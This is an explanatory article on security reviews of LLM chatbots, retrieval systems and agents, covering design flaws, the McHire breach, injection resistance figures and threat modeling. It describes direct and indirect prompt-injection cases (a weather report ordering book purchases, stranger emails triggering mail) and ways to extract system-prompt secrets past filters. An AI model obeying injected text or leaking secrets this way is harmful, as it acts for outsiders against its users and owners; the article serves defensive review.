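# How security reviews find design flaws in chatbots, retrieval systems and AI agents

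## Design flaws and how chatbots, retrieval systems and agents are built

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use these models to build chatbots that answer customers, assistants that answer from a firm's own documents, and agents that can send email, query databases or change files. Security reviewers look for ways that an outsider, or a user with limited rights, could make one of these applications disclose data or take actions that its owner never meant to allow. Some weaknesses are coding mistakes. Others, which security engineers call design flaws, come from how the parts fit together and remain even when every line of code does what its author intended.

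### Flaws and bugs

The term "design flaw" is older than language models. It means a weakness in a system's structure or assumptions, which remains even if the code is correct. An implementation bug, by contrast, is an error in code that a programmer can fix without changing the design. *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) lists an off-by-one error in an array reference and a call to the wrong system function as typical bugs. According to the document, a flaw may also show up in code, but it comes from a mistake or oversight in the design. The document grew out of a workshop where academics and practitioners from companies such as Google, Twitter and RSA compared the flaws that their own design reviews had found. The engineers' association IEEE had just founded its Center for Secure Design to shift some of the field's attention from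 bugs to flaws.

Most of the ten entries are written as advice, and several apply directly to language models. One is never to assume trust, so a component that runs where an attacker can tamper with it should not make security decisions. Another is to authorize after authenticating. A cash machine authenticates a customer by checking their card and PIN, but it must still check how much that customer may withdraw.

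The most widely applicable entry is to keep data strictly separate from control instructions. Suppose a web shop builds each database command by inserting the visitor's search term into a string. A visitor who knows the query language can then type a search term that the database interprets as part of the command. The standard fix is to pass the term as a separate parameter, which the database never treats as a command.

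Static analysers read source code without running it and look for patterns that programmers know to be dangerous, such as that glued-together string. In *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, Gary McGraw, a software-security specialist who also took part in the IEEE workshop, credits these tools with impressive progress against bugs but argues that flaws require threat modeling and architectural risk analysis instead. He has done much to popularise architectural risk analysis, in which people study a system's design, identify what could go wrong, and rank the results by likelihood and damage.

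A scanner rarely finds a design flaw because the problem is missing code, which gives it nothing to match. For example, MITRE's *CWE-862*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that never check whether a user has permission to do what they ask. MITRE rates automated static analysis of source code as only partly effective at finding this weakness, and rates architecture or design review "High". Scanners have difficulty with permission schemes that a company wrote for itself. Some functions are also meant to be open to everyone, so a tool that reports every missing check will raise false alarms. Whether a check is needed depends on what the designers intended, which the code may not record.

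McGraw put the point more strongly in a 2006 mailing-list exchange, writing that "it is just not possible to find design flaws by staring at code". Williams (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, asked whether this means that nobody can find the design flaws in a system with no documentation. The objection is fair, because a patient reader can reconstruct the design from the code and then examine it. But judging the lines one at a time, as most scanners do, does not work. The border between bugs and design flaws is also not sharp. In the slides *How to Avoid the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, McGraw places defects along a continuum and concedes that "dividing things into two piles is never very clean".

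### A chatbot

Suppose a public library has a chatbot on its website. When a visitor types a question, the browser sends it to the library's server, where ordinary code assembles the context window, which is all the text that a model receives for one response. The context window starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to answer questions about the library, be polite and keep answers short. The conversation so far comes next, then the new question. The model keeps no record of the conversation between responses, so the code sends the whole exchange again each time.

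The model returns text, which the server logs and the browser displays. In a plain chatbot, no other code acts on that text.

The model receives the developer's instructions and the visitor's question as one run of text. This makes possible prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the user types it. For example, a visitor tells the library's chatbot to forget its brief and talk like a pirate, and the chatbot gives the opening hours in pirate talk. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* from the security firm NCC Group, traces the weakness to the lack of separation between data and code in current models. The web shop had the same problem, but a model has no separate slot whose contents it is certain to treat only as data.

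The pirate answer does little harm, since the visitor who caused it is also the one who reads it. The risk is greater if the developer has put something secret into the system prompt. Brauchler's example is a chatbot whose instructions contain a key to another service and an order not to reveal it. A visitor may be able to get the model to repeat the key, because the order is only more text in the same window.

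### A chatbot with a retrieval pipeline

The library now wants answers drawn from its own documents, so it adds a retrieval pipeline, a set of components that search a document store and put the results in the context window. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Code first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, code searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the context window, alongside the system prompt and the question. The model then generates its answer from this combined text.

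Adding retrieval changes little about the output, which the browser still displays as text, but it lets anyone who can put a document in the store add text to the model's input. That group is small and known if the store holds only policies written by the library's staff, but it includes strangers if the store also holds book reviews from the public.

Prompt injection is indirect when it arrives through content the model reads rather than from the user. Brauchler describes an application that summarises forum threads, in which an attacker posts a comment that makes the model misbehave for whoever requests a summary. In a harmless version, the attacker asks any program summarising the thread to finish with a joke about cats, and the next reader to make an ordinary request gets a summary with the joke. This matters to a reviewer because the attacker may have no account at all, whereas a direct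 attacker is a user whose account and permissions the application can identify. The effects of indirect injection also occur in another person's session.

### An agent with tools

An agent is a system in which a model chooses tool calls in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a systematic review of 85 papers, uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which an agent takes in information from its surroundings, carries out plans of several steps, invokes tools or runs code, and updates a stored state according to what happened.

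The phrase "the model uses a tool" hides the part that matters most for security. A tool call is structured text that the model writes and the application executes. Suppose the library's agent can renew loans:

1. The developer's code places a list of tools in the context window, with each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs.
2. A visitor asks to renew a book. The model produces a short passage containing the name of the renewal tool and a loan number. At this stage no loan has changed.
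3. Application code reads the passage, finds the function with that name and runs it on the library's database, using credentials that the application holds.
4. The code pastes the result, say a new due date, into the context window and calls the model again. The model then produces either another tool call or an answer for the visitor.

Hossain and colleagues credit this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, an early framework that served as a blueprint for later agents.

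The model in this arrangement can reach the database and the mail server only through the application. When people say that a model sent an email, they mean that ordinary code in the application sent one because of text the model produced. That code can refuse the call, check that the loan belongs to the visitor, or ask a person first. If it does none of this, anyone who can influence the model's text can also affect the library's database.

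Tool results also give attackers more ways to inject text. When an agent opens a web page or an email, a stranger's words enter its context window, and the model's next output may be another tool call. The injected comment that could spoil a summary in the forum example could determine what an agent does. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* attributes most real-world failures to the code that connects the parts, not to the model itself. A well-known case from 2025 fits that description.

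### Three weaknesses, flaw or bug

McHire is a recruitment site where applicants for jobs at McDonald's restaurants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. Carroll and Curry (2025), in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describe how they got into its back end in a review of a few hours. They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed to choose from a list of preset replies. They then found a login for Paradox.ai staff that accepted "123456" as both username and password. It made them administrators of a test restaurant, where they could see no real applicants. A second weakness exposed real applicants' records. An internal interface returned any applicant's record on request, without checking that the account had a right to it.

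The amount of data exposed is disputed. Carroll and Curry reported that it included the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. In its *Responsible Security Update*, Paradox.ai (2025) replied that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most contained no candidate's personal information. It added that the researchers had viewed seven records, five with personal details, and that it had found no other intruder in its logs. The larger figure therefore refers to the data the interface could reach, and neither side claims that anyone copied all of it.

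The default password was a failure of upkeep rather than a bug in the code or a flaw in the design, because Paradox.ai could fix it by changing the password or, better, by closing the account, which nobody had used since 2019. The login process does raise a design question, because the site tried to send restaurant owners through McDonald's single sign-on system but kept a second login that required only a password. Arce and colleagues recommend one authentication mechanism that nobody can bypass. None of this involves language models, and a scheduling website could have had the same trouble.

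The missing permission check matters more. Carroll and Curry note that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the interface as they did, so a strong password on the test account would still have left it open to all those users. The missing check is also harder to classify because, according to MITRE, developers can omit such a check during design or coding. The most useful way to tell which happened is to ask what the repair would involve.

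Suppose the library's renewal tool never checks whose loan it renews. If the design sends every tool call through one permission function and a programmer forgot to connect this tool, the problem is a bug that one line of code can fix. But if every tool runs under one powerful account and the application never passes along the visitor's identity, the problem is a design flaw, because the programmer has nothing to check against until somebody decides how the system should pass identity to its tools. Paradox.ai says it patched its interface within hours of the report, which suggests a bug, though an outsider cannot be sure.

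Missing checks also existed in websites long before language models, and MITRE's recent examples include a WordPress chatbot plugin that exposed a secret key because it lacked a check. A model adds another route to the unguarded function, since a stranger's text may now influence which loan number the model supplies.

An assistant that reads its owner's incoming mail and can also send mail can be insecure even if its code has no errors. A stranger can send a message containing instructions, and when the assistant opens it, the model may call the sending tool. The permission check passes because the owner is allowed to read and send mail, and no component malfunctions. The weakness is that the model reads strangers' text in the same context window in which it can decide to send mail in the owner's name. A reviewer can see this on a diagram before anyone writes the program.

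This is a clear design flaw, and it is largely specific to language models. Conventional mail programs have had related trouble when they ran scripts inside messages, but developers could switch the scripts off and still show the text. An assistant has to read the text to be useful. Brauchler concludes that designers should treat a model that handles untrusted data as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. Where they have not, he expects to find weaknesses in the architecture.

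### How an architecture review differs from other assessments

An architecture review examines what a system's structure permits. In McGraw's chapter *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, published by InformIT, analysts read the specifications, study the code, try the software if it already runs, and argue about how the product works, since disagreement among its builders often reveals an unexamined assumption. Analysts can begin before there is a program to attack.

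A penetration test needs a running system. Testers try to break in within an agreed time and scope. Success proves that one particular route works, while failure proves much less. Paradox.ai admitted that its penetration tests had not found the problem at McHire. Krebs on Security (2025) adds that the company had announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two recognised security standards. Paradox.ai explained that its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at that time. Such an audit compares an organisation's controls with a list of requirements, and a company can meet them all while one interface exposes other people's records.

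Red teaming for harmful content instead tests whether a model will produce material that its developer forbids, such as abuse or instructions for building a weapon. The mail assistant could pass every such test and still have its design flaw, because a polite request to forward last month's invoices contains no harmful content. The request is dangerous because of who wrote it and what the application will do in response.

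An evaluation of the model alone measures its performance on a fixed set of tasks, which may test how often it obeys injected instructions. The result is useful to a reviewer, but it cannot establish whether an application is safe. RAND points out that two systems with similar capabilities can attract different attacks and need different safeguards, depending on how their owners build and deploy them. For example, the library's first chatbot and the mail assistant could use the same model, with the same score. If one injection in a thousand succeeds, the library's chatbot will occasionally answer like a pirate, but a stranger who can send the mail assistant a thousand messages will have a fair chance of getting an email sent under the owner's name.

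## How far a model's output can be trusted

The mail assistant is insecure because it can send mail while its context window contains a stranger's text. Security reviewers have a general rule for such cases, called the least-trusted-input rule, that a model's output deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in its context window. Trust here means what the system's owner would allow a person to do, and has little to do with honesty.

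### The least-trusted-input rule

*When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler's slides for the Black Hat security conference, describes an assistant that can buy products, delete the user's account, add friends and look up the weather. A user asks about today's weather. The application fetches a report from an outside weather service and pastes it into the context window. The report gives the weather as sunny, then adds an instruction to buy the author's book a hundred times. The purchasing tool is still available, so the model's next output may be a purchase that the user didn't request but is charged for.

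The user may buy books, but the weather service has no right to buy them on the user's behalf. The design comes close to letting it do so, because the model can call the purchasing tool while reading text the service wrote.

The argument for the rule runs as follows:

1. Models have no dependable internal separation of instructions from data.
2. Whoever supplies part of the input may therefore be able to steer the output.
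3. So the application should let the output do only what it would let the least trusted supplier of input do.

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* applies this rule to a model whose context window holds fixed text from the developer, a user's question and public product reviews. The model's output should be trusted no more than the reviewers, who are not trusted at all. The rule also applies between people with accounts, so a model that reads an ordinary user's text should not have an administrator's powers.

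A person normally keeps the same rights throughout a session, but a model's trustworthiness can change from one response to the next. For example, giving the model a purchasing tool is acceptable while its context window contains only text from the developer and the user, but not after a weather report from another source is added. NCC Group therefore wants the application to change which tools are available as the contents of the window change.

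Output derived from untrusted text therefore stays untrusted when it is passed to another model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review causes the model to include further instructions in its summary. The summary becomes part of the conversation, which the application sends again with the next question. If the user then asks to change a delivery address, the model receives the attacker's instructions even though the new request doesn't involve any reviews. NCC Group concludes that a model trusted with sensitive operations should never receive such output, however much later.

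The corollary has an exception when ordinary code accepts only a number or a choice from a fixed list, because the first model's output then has no room for an instruction. For example, a temperature of 22 degrees may be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction to order books. Brauchler recommends such restrictions for this reason.

### Whether models separate instructions from data

The web shop's problem with search terms has a complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against expecting one for prompt injection. SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. The web shop's fix works because carrying out a command and storing a value are different operations in a database.

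A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model bases its prediction on both that sentence and the recruiter's request. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the proper place, or mark where the data begins and ends, but in his view these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks.

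He therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this one. He advises limiting the damage, and borrows a version of the least-trusted-input rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level.

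A practical objection to this reasoning is that a model without any built-in barrier could still learn to ignore injected instructions so reliably that the missing barrier hardly matters. Finding out how close models have come to this requires measurement.

### Resistance figures from 2026

Most of the figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. The main outside tester is Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of several model developers and of the British and American government testing institutes, analysed a competition in which attackers used indirect prompt injection to try to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and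 that some succeeded against every model.

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a set of 1,810. Both sets are fixed, so the attacks do not adapt to the model under test.

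Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to what works. In December 2026 Gray Swan opened a public record of its own tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises it. The figures for Opus 5 below are for the model without added safeguards, and those from adaptive tests are with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Kind of attack | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
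|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 fixed attacks | 15 | 2.0% (0.2% for one attempt) | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% (3.1% for one attempt) | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
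| Claude Opus 5, writing code | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios (0.56% of attempts) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios (0.54% of attempts) | Anthropic |

The best models now resist the great majority of known attacks, and they have improved quickly. Against Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, 7.03% of adaptive attempts succeeded in the coding test and 7.14% in the computer test. The choice of model also matters, since a company that hosts Nemotron itself starts with far weaker protection than one that uses Gemini.

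Comparisons across the rows need care. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% on one set of attacks and 27.0% on the other, so part of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra may come from the test. OpenAI also submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Model rankings can also reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own rates for three variants of GPT-5.6 under indirect attack: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's attacks, as Anthropic reports them, Luna was the weakest of the three, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, and Terra was the second weakest, at 30.4%.

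Astra's best results come from OpenAI's internal test, in which OpenAI reports that it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. The test may favour Astra because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. The 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is a better guide to how Astra handles attacks from other sources, though the two tests' rates also differ because one counts single attempts and the other counts fifteen.

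Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the items private, so developers cannot train on them. It pays for these public evaluations itself, but it is not entirely independent of the industry because it also supplies testing tools to developers it rates.

Attacks adapted to a specific defence are a harder test of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Shade's coding attacks were refined on earlier models before being tried on Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed in more than 13 of the 40 scenarios.

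Results also depend on the setting, so a reviewer can infer little about an agent that operates a graphical interface from tests of the same model in a coding environment. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th.

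The strongest claim of success against prompt injection concerns web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran with "auto mode", which filters both incoming text and outgoing tool calls. Without those filters, attackers succeeded in 11 of the scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The article also notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

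Finding no failures in 129 scenarios also does not rule out vulnerabilities. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of that size would still contain no failures about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for scenarios that Anthropic missed, rather than drawing at random from its collection.

### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, it is about 18% for 100 attempts and 86% for 1,000, and anyone can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing.

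Real attempts are rarely independent, and in published tests success usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's success rates for attacks on that older model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%.

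An average attack success rate can mislead an application's owner, partly because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. When Shade attacked Opus 5 in the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, Shade would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. The risk is much higher than the average suggests for an application that resembles the vulnerable scenario, and lower for one that resembles any of the other 13.

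Attacks may also resemble each other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research suggesting that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times. A hundred versions of one idea are closer to one attempt than to a hundred, so the formula is too pessimistic for an attacker with only one idea. For the same reason, a test with thousands of attacks may cover few kinds of attack.

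The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn. If an attacker's first 50 failures teach them enough to raise the success rate from 1% to 2%, the chance of success within 100 attempts rises from 63% to 78%. An attacker who finds wording that works on one user's assistant can also send it to everyone else who uses the same product, so those users' assistants will tend to fail together.

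Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the application and risk being noticed with every extra attempt. This argument is reasonable for an agent inside one company but weaker for a product that anyone can buy, since an attacker can practise on their own copy unseen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk, which is a fair description for a tool that can spend money or delete files.

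The measurements therefore support a modest version of the rule's premise. Good models usually keep instructions and data apart, but nobody can yet depend on them to do so.

### Steering without instructions

NCC Group states that attackers who supply substantial input can significantly manipulate a model's output or even control it completely. The test results suggest that full control is now uncommon in the best models, so it is safer to conclude from weak separation that whoever supplies the text may be able to steer the output. This weaker claim still supports the rule, because a designer has to plan for the attempt that works.

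The other adjustment strengthens the rule, because a source can steer a model without giving it any instructions. Suppose the weather service reports a storm that does not exist, and a travel agent built on a model cancels the user's trip. The model correctly treated the report as data, but the user still lost the trip because an outsider lied. Better resistance to injection would not have helped, because the application let an unverified report trigger an action that the weather service had no authority to order.

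### The objection that the rule forbids useful agents

Applied literally, the rule would prevent agents from doing much of what people want from them. A mail assistant reads messages from strangers, so it could do only what a stranger is allowed to do, which is send mail to the owner. A shopping agent reads sellers' descriptions, and a coding agent reads packages written by people its user doesn't know. If these agents lost access to their tools as soon as they read outside text, they could do little more than write summaries.

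One reason to hold a model to a stricter standard than an employee is that copies of a model share the same weaknesses. Employers give authority to people who read strangers' mail, although some of them will fall for a fraud. But employees differ, so a letter that deceives one may not deceive the next. Anthropic notes that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a target.

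The rule is also less strict than a literal reading suggests. Permissions depend on what is in the context window at the time, so the weather assistant can keep its purchasing tool for any response that does not involve the weather report. Some designs go further and keep untrusted text and the authority to act in separate parts of the system. Where separation is impossible, NCC Group's fallback is to have a person confirm a purchase before it goes through.

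The objection is right about agents that have to act on strangers' text without waiting for anyone, because following the rule would remove the reason for building them. Their owners have to decide whether they can accept a stranger occasionally controlling the agent. David C concludes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. A library could reasonably accept that risk for an agent that only renews loans, because the worst result is a book returned late. It should be much more reluctant if the agent can delete borrowers' accounts.

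### Prompts and filters used as access controls

An access control decides who may see or do what. Developers who overlook the least-trusted-input rule often use a guardrail for this instead. A guardrail is a filter, classifier or instruction that makes unwanted behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose the library's application puts the records of every borrower named Smith into the context window, and the system prompt tells the model to discuss only the record of the Smith who is asking. The chatbot may work perfectly in a demonstration, but only that instruction keeps a visitor from seeing the other Smiths' records.

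At McHire, an interface did not check permissions at all. Here the designers considered permissions but left the decision to a component that the visitor can influence. A reviewer can find this flaw by crossing the guardrail off the diagram and asking what a visitor could then reach. The guardrail was serving as an access control if removing it would expose other people's records, but not if it would only change the chatbot's tone. In a broader version of this exercise, reviewers treat the model itself as an attacker.

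Secrets in the system prompt are a common form of the flaw. A developer can add a filter that blocks any answer containing a secret key, but the filter looks for the key in its original form. Brauchler points out that a user may persuade the model to spell the key out piece by piece or encode it. The filter's author would have to anticipate every way of writing the key.

An application can also leak its system prompt when it hides the model's full answer from the user. Brauchler describes an application that accepts a joke and returns only "funny" or "unfunny". If a user can make that verdict depend on the system prompt, each reply leaks one yes-or-no fact about it. Suppose the prompt contains a random key of 20 characters, each drawn from a set of 64. Identifying each character takes six yes-or-no answers, so in principle 120 replies could be enough to recover the key. In practice the model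 will sometimes answer wrongly, but the user can repeat a question to be more certain.

The fix is to keep the secret out of the context window. Application code can hold the key and attach it when making a tool call. The library's code can check which Smith has logged in and fetch only that record. No prompt can then extract the other records, because the model does not have them. But a visitor who cannot learn a key may still persuade the model to make a harmful call with it, so the code must check what each call is allowed to do. Developers should also assume that users will eventually read the rest of the system prompt.

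A second model that checks a suspicious document has to read it, so under the corollary its verdict should be trusted no more than the document's author. An attacker can write text aimed at both models. Brauchler adds that safe and dangerous inputs are not separate classes. A request to forward an invoice to the accounts department may be routine in one email and theft in another, with identical wording. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because they only match words, while a model can judge meaning. As David C observes, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

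Brauchler compares today's reliance on guardrails to an imagined history of the web in which developers met every threat with a web application firewall, a filter that checks incoming requests for signs of attack, and seldom built other defenses. His slides list the results of such neglect, including administrator passwords exposed through a retrieval pipeline and attackers' code running inside a company's cloud. The slides don't name the companies, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the damage better architecture would have prevented.

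### Guardrails as a second layer

Guardrails are still useful, and NCC Group accepts them as supplementary controls, like firewalls for websites. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced the number of scenarios in which Opus 5 failed from 13 to 4 out of 40. In the browser test, Anthropic reports that auto mode reduced Claude Mythos 5's failures from 71 in 129 scenarios to none. An owner who has knowingly given an agent more authority than the least-trusted-input rule allows has good reason to want this protection.

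Auto mode checks incoming text and outgoing tool calls. If each check misses one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. Anthropic expects the two layers to fail independently because they check different things. This is plausible, but the assumption of independence failed for repeated attempts, and an attacker who knows about both layers will try to find text that passes both. Not every filter helps every model. Mythos 5 failed in 11 of 40 scenarios with the coding filter on and 8 without it, though its failure rate per attempt was slightly lower with the filter, at 0.41% compared with 0.45%.

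Other companies also layer their defenses. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft uses strengthened system prompts, spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart, and a product that detects injections. Microsoft has also developed a separate method that tracks the flow of information and enforces limits in code. The difference between detecting injections and enforcing limits in code matters to buyers, because a vendor can measure how often a detector works but cannot promise that it always will. David C advises caution about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

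Guardrails can also help an owner notice an attack before it succeeds. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, and their early attempts may cause failed tool calls. David C recommends recording enough of the model's input, output and tool use to spot these attempts. Even if a filter eventually misses an attack, the attempts it blocked earlier can warn the owner, as long as someone is reading the log.

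## Mapping a system and its trust boundaries

To apply the least-trusted-input rule, a reviewer has to know which text reaches the model and what the surrounding code does with the model's output. Often nobody at the company knows both, because the people who wrote the prompt may never have spoken to the people who run the payment system. So reviewers spend the first half of a review mapping the system.

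In threat modeling, security engineers describe a system and then work out how someone could abuse it. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces this to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. The questions put the work in order but don't describe specific attacks, so a team that has never heard of prompt injection could answer all four and still miss it.

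### Scope and evidence

A security review of a chatbot usually needs to cover more than the model and its prompt, though the company requesting it may have only those in mind. Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* draws on NCC Group's assessments of dozens of AI applications. Like RAND, it places most of the serious risk outside the model, in mistaken assumptions about how AI systems interact with conventional components. The scope should therefore include every service the model can affect and every form or inbox where outsiders can submit text that the model reads.

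Reviewers should also write down what they leave out. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude poisoned training data from their threat model because the system's owner uses a ready-made model and relies on the supplier's contract for protection. Once the exclusion is written down, someone can check whether the contract covers data poisoning.

The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) prefers to start when the requirements are mostly settled but no users depend on the features yet, since changes are still cheap. It considers the work useful at any later stage too. The reviewers then ask for evidence:

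- The system prompt, and the code that fills the rest of the context window. Any secret or access rule that developers left in the prompt will show up here.
- The tool definitions. An email tool with a free recipient field can write to anyone, while one that accepts only a ticket number can write only to the person who opened the ticket.
- The credentials. Reviewers need to know which account each tool uses and what that account may do. They don't need the password.
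- The data stores, with a list of who can write to each and who can read it.
- The logs. A few complete context windows from real use often contain text that nobody thought to mention. Logs also hold copies of private data, so they belong on the map as stores.

Brauchler would add the expected data formats and the random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices so that testers can repeat a result. He also recommends giving testers access to someone who knows the design well. Some attacks would take too long to try in a paid review, and an architect can often say in a few minutes whether the conditions for such an attack exist.

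### Why reviewers ask for full access

In a test from outside, reviewers see only what an ordinary user sees. Brauchler argued in 2024 that this suits AI applications badly, because models respond slowly, answer the same input differently each time, and produce large amounts of text to read. He also cited a lack of advanced tools, but that objection is weaker now that automated attackers such as Shade exist. The variable answers are still a problem. If an attack on a refund tool fails ten times, an outside tester can't tell whether the application blocked it or the model happened to resist it. A reviewer with the source code can see whether anything checks calls to the tool.

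Shostack distinguishes a system's creators from outside analysts, such as scientists or consumers comparing products, whose limited information restricts the methods they can use. Outsiders can still find serious flaws, as Carroll and Curry did at McHire.

Reviewers with full access can still be misled, because documents describe what the builders meant to build. An architecture page may still show a permission check that a developer removed last year. Reviewers therefore compare the documents with the code and logs, and confirm the most important findings on the running system.

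### An example: a shop's support assistant

In this example, an online shop has an assistant that chats with customers on its website and answers email sent to its support address. A source is anything that supplies text to the model, and a sink is anything that uses the model's output. The assistant has five sources and four sinks.

| Part | Role | What the reviewer notes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | Source | Written by whoever is chatting |
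| Help articles | Source | Written by the shop's staff |
| Product reviews | Source | Written by anyone with an account |
| Incoming email | Source | Written by anyone at all |
| Order records | Source | Created by the shop's code, but with a delivery note that the customer types |
| Chat window | Sink | Displays text and loads images from any web address in the answer |
| Refund tool | Sink | Uses a payment account that can refund any order |
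| Email tool | Sink | Sends from the shop's address to any recipient |
| Memory store | Sink | Keeps notes that return to the context window in later conversations |

The reviewer turns this list into a data flow diagram. All such diagrams share four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025, *ThreMoLIA*). On the shop's diagram, customers, reviewers and people who send email are external entities on the left. The application code is a process in the middle, and the model is a second process beside it. The help articles, product reviews, order records and memory notes are data stores. Arrows carry text from all five sources into the application, from there to the model, and back. More arrows lead from the application to the four sinks, and one leads back from the memory store.

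No arrow runs directly from the model to the refund tool, because the application carries out every call.

The reviewer then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts trusted to different degrees. Trail of Bits places a boundary wherever a security control governs a connection or should govern it, and calls a group of parts that share boundaries a trust zone. The reviewer should therefore draw a boundary before the shop's refund tool, even though no control guards it, and note the missing control. The boundary is needed because the application passes on calls written by a model that may have just read a stranger's email. A conventional diagram might put the application and refund tool in one zone because they run on the same servers.

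The order records also include text that customers write, in the delivery note, though they look trustworthy because they sit in the shop's own database. The reviewer can catch this by labelling each arrow with the people who could have written its contents. These labels also help prepare for the source-sink matrix, in which the reviewer pairs every source with every sink.

### Aids to finding threats

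Once reviewers have the diagram, published lists of threats can help them identify what could go wrong. The best known is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Reviewers consider these threats for each part of the diagram. For the shop's refund tool, for example, they would check whether the log shows who asked for a refund.

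Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a system that answers medical questions using patient records. Their diagram has five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes, four data stores and eight boundaries. With STRIDE they found ordinary threats, such as stolen passwords and altered logs, that a reviewer focused on prompts could overlook. They also listed prompt injection, but they had combined STRIDE with two catalogues of attacks on AI systems to do so. A reviewer would not know from the word "tampering" alone that a sentence in a document can redirect a program.

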